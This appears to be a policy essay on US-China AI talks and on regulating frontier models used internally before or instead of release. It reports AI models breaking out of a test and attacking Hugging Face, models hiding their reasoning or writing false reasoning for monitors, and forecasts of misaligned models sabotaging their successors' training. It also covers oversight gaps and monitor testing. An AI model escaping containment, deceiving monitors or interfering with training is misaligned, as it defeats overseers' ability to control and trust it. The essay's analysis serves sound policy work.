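American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in September 2026, just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments then agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

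If a Chinese model broke out of a test and attacked an American company, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, a quick explanation through a channel like this might stop Washington from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

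Bessent came close to that subject on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*). That would leave each country free to release whatever it liked, but shared tests are a necessary step towards shared limits.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

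That same week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Such controls could make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. They also give China another reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to count.

| | Who starts a review | Who judges the evidence | Who can stop the release | Who can lift or overturn the stop |
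|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Not specified | The forum | Member governments, within their own markets | Not specified |
| An AI agency like the IAEA | The agency, through inspections | The agency | The national government | The national government |
| China's registration | The developer, by applying | The internet regulator | The internet regulator, for public services in China | The internet regulator |
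| US-China incident channel | Either government, after an incident | Each government separately | Nobody, through the channel | Not applicable |

### Does restraint at home give the lead to others?

Bessent said in November that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On this view, any restraint that China doesn't share makes the United States less safe.

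The argument is much stronger against a long pause in training than against a delayed release. During a 30-day review, the developer can keep training its next model, so it loses some revenue but little of its technical lead. Withholding a model may also slow foreign rivals, because they can't distil a model they can't use. A two-year halt in training, however, would erase a seven-month lead, since it would last more than three times as long.

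Two countries may each gain by racing even if a disaster would hurt both, although that shared risk is usually given as a reason for them to agree. Suppose getting ahead is worth $1 trillion to a country and costs its rival the same, and each country that races adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost both of them $50 trillion. If both race, neither gets ahead and each expects to lose $1 trillion. If both hold back, neither loses anything. But each gains by racing, whatever the other does, because the $1 trillion advantage is worth more than the extra $500 billion in expected damage.

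So the shared danger gives them a reason to agree but doesn't make them keep the agreement, though the risk of detection might. Suppose the rival starts racing as soon as it catches a cheater, which wipes out the cheater's advantage. Cheating then gains $500 billion if it goes unnoticed and loses $1 trillion if it doesn't, so on average it loses money once the chance of detection is above one in three. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss too much of it to verify compliance, provided they catch the rest early.

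This result depends heavily on how dangerous each government believes racing is. If a government thinks racing adds only a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of detection has to be above 90% to deter it. Persuading a sceptical government that the danger is real, for example through joint testing, could therefore help as much as better inspections.

The two countries also share some dangers more than others. Each might want a model that is good at cyberattacks for use against the other, but neither gains much if terrorists can download one that can help design a pathogen. An agreement not to publish the weights of such models therefore seems more achievable than a general pause. Each country could check the other's published models by downloading and testing them, without sending inspectors. Both could still build these models and use them in secret, though.

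## Models used inside the company before or instead of release

A developer can also use its own model in secret without breaking any rule about releases. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release in March 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the release, as a careful developer should. But a law that applied only on release would not have covered how the company used the model in the meantime.

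Some models may never be released. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with a model that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. One thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger one that they kept internal. A regulator that tested only the cheaper models would learn little about the stronger one.

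### What can go wrong without a release

Spies or criminals can steal a model's weights as soon as training produces them. Testing a model before release does little to prevent theft, as Chan (2025) pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The most advanced unreleased models can be especially hard to assess, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), so it may be unclear what a thief has gained.

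Employees could misuse a model too. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that developers often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists bioweapons development and large cyberattacks among the ways an insider might misuse such a model.

The model itself might also act against its developer's wishes. At least one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's first real-world loss-of-control incidents all began with internal use.

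Humans check little of what AI agents do inside the companies. In August Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and human reviewers look at about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total, so the reviewers see at most one in a million. Employees also see some of what their own agents do, so this isn't the only human check. But if an incident produced 5,000 serious flags, reviewers working at the usual rate would need almost two years to read them.

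An agent can keep running for hours even when a monitor flags its behaviour quickly. In one case at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

Internal models also speed up work on their successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a human and could run up to five times as fast without the wait, so a developer racing its competitors has a strong reason to remove people from the process.

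Pistillo and colleagues fear a cycle in which a misaligned model interferes with the training or testing of a more capable successor, which is then also misaligned. This is still a forecast, but they report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. People still make the final decision to release a model, but they rely on test results that AI agents increasingly filter and summarise.

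### Employees who doubt their own models

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the monitors.

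Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders narrower products for business or science. Something like this has already happened in mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the public received the proof but not the model.

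OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees. But Anthropic's answer points to the main problem with internal-only use. It protects the public from misuse by outsiders without removing the risks of theft or loss of control.

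### What the rules require inside the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use doesn't trigger the public transparency report. But a large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

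Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". Thirty thousand agents would surely count, but a trial by one research team might not. Officials also receive only summaries, not the underlying test data, and the law gives them no independent way to check the company's claims. New York's law has nearly identical clauses.

The written rules in the EU's Code of Practice are stricter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* bars a developer from going ahead with developing, using or selling a model if the risk is unacceptable. The developer must also run lighter tests at chosen points along the way, and normally has to protect the weights until it publishes or deletes them. But it doesn't have to give the AI Office a detailed report until the model goes on the market. That report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build other models,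 so officials may learn about months of internal use only afterwards. If the model never goes on the market, they may not learn about that use at all.

The AI Act's reach is also uncertain. Kwon and Casper think it would cover most models that a company uses internally in the EU, but nobody has tested this reading. The Act might not cover a model that only staff in California use.

Anthropic's framework would require the six-monthly risk report to cover any internal models that are "substantially riskier" than the public ones. The agency could act if an assessment found that models "as deployed" posed a significant risk. That phrase could cover internal use, since the framework elsewhere refers to models a developer "deploys internally", but the wording is open to dispute. The framework would also require a security programme, but weak security isn't one of the violations that would let the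 agency block a model.

| | Before internal use | What officials receive | Who can stop internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A review under the developer's own framework, if the use is extensive | A confidential summary, normally every three months | The developer |
| EU Code | The developer must find the risk acceptable | A general framework, then a detailed report by the time of market release | The developer |
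| Anthropic's framework | No separate review | A risk report every six months | The developer, and possibly the agency or a court |

A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would bar developers from deploying a model unless they cooperate with government evaluators, but it counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper think a company could break the rules for years with a model it used only internally before anyone noticed.

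The Hugging Face breach made Congress pay more attention to this. Ted Lieu's shutdown bill was a response to the breach, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

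### When blocking a release makes matters worse

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that government power over deployment may not address most of the risk. If the main dangers are theft, loss of control and automated research, they begin before the government can act and continue while it blocks the release.

Blocking a model's release could increase its developer's lead. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B and trains a model that doubles the speed of AI research. An agency finds that the model is also good at cyberattacks and blocks its release for six months, but A's staff can still use it. In those six months, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 months without the model, while B makes six months of progress, so A's lead grows from three months to nine. If A had released the model and B had used it too, the lead would have stayed at three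 months.

While the release is blocked, A can also do research on the chips that would have served customers, although it loses the revenue. Outsiders can't look for faults in the model the way Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But releasing the model would have doubled B's speed as well. People who worry mainly about one company gaining too much power should dislike this block, but those who worry about the overall pace of AI might still prefer it.

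However, the block does prevent misuse well, which was the agency's aim. If one person in ten million would use the model for a serious attack, there would be about ten such people among 100 million users, but almost certainly none on a staff of 5,000.

Whether Greenblatt is right depends on how much of the risk comes from public access rather than internal use. Suppose that over six months, public access carries a 2% chance of disaster through misuse, and internal use carries a 1% chance through theft or loss of control. Blocking the release would then remove about two thirds of the risk, and would do more harm than good only if it more than tripled the risk from internal use. If the two figures were swapped, it would remove only a third. Blocking a release therefore makes the most sense for a model that could help users make a pathogen, and the least sense for one whose main danger is speeding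 up its developer's research.

The protection against misuse also ends once rivals publish something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, whose weights came out 11 days after Moonshot announced it. But many of those who can download the model can't use it, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips to run it.

An agency could reduce the harm from blocking a release by letting defenders use the model. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of releases, giving defenders the newest model first leaves attackers a generation behind. The benefit depends on the gap between the two sides, not on how capable the newest model is. Most defenders get no benefit if the model stays entirely internal. Limited access, like Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview, would help them and make the developer's advantage less exclusive.

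### Moving the review earlier

Only a review before training can prevent dangerous weights from being created. But the reviewers would have no model to test, so they would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its previous models. If 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour stood idle during a 30-day review, the developer would lose about $144 million, though it could probably use them for other work. It would also have to show officials its research plans, which rivals and foreign spies would want to obtain.

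A review before internal use would give officials a real model to test, and it could prevent most accidents and insider misuse. But it would be hard to decide when use begins. Kwon and Casper note that a model may move gradually from experiments to everyday work, and that developers can keep modifying it. If a developer makes a new version every two weeks and each review takes 30 days, two newer versions will be ready before the first is approved. The law could limit reviews to large jumps in capability or to new permissions, such as letting a model start training runs by itself.

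This kind of review would be intrusive, because officials would need access to the company's systems and to versions of the model without safeguards. But other industries accept similar oversight. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the US drug regulator before and during testing.

Reviews at fixed intervals, like the quarterly assessments Helen Toner suggested, cause the least delay because work continues in the meantime. But a model that staff start using the day after one review could be in use for three months before the next review. The EU Code instead requires a developer to update its report on a marketed model after a material change, but the developer judges what is material, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

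Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test internal models and read their reasoning. For this work, according to Wiblin in *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a malicious Claude could launch a rogue deployment there. The companies had no editorial control over METR's public report, but could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed.

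That arrangement protects trade secrets but makes the findings harder for others to check. Pistillo and colleagues say that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. A government reviewer with legal powers could insist on seeing everything, but it would then hold valuable secrets that could be stolen.

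Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report how well their oversight works without revealing much about their research. A company could plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a hidden backdoor in some code, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests its screeners similarly, by projecting fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. They also want each company to list the decisions it reserves for humans, such as whether to deploy a model internally, and to report any case in which an AI agent made one of them.

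### Joint delays and joint pauses

If several developers agree to delay their releases, each can still use its best model to build the next one. A six-month delay would protect the public from misuse for that period and give defenders some time to prepare. But the developers could keep competing in private, and the models they released afterwards might be much more capable than the ones they had held back.

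A joint pause on development would address more of the internal risk. If nobody trains a larger model, there are no new weights to steal and no agents to control that are more capable than the current ones. But developers could keep using existing models to look for better training methods, so they would also need to limit how they use AI for research.

A pause is also much harder to check than a delayed release, particularly if inspectors have to verify what AI agents are being used for. Developers that don't trust each other may therefore find it easier to agree to delay releases together, even if they are more worried about what happens inside the companies.
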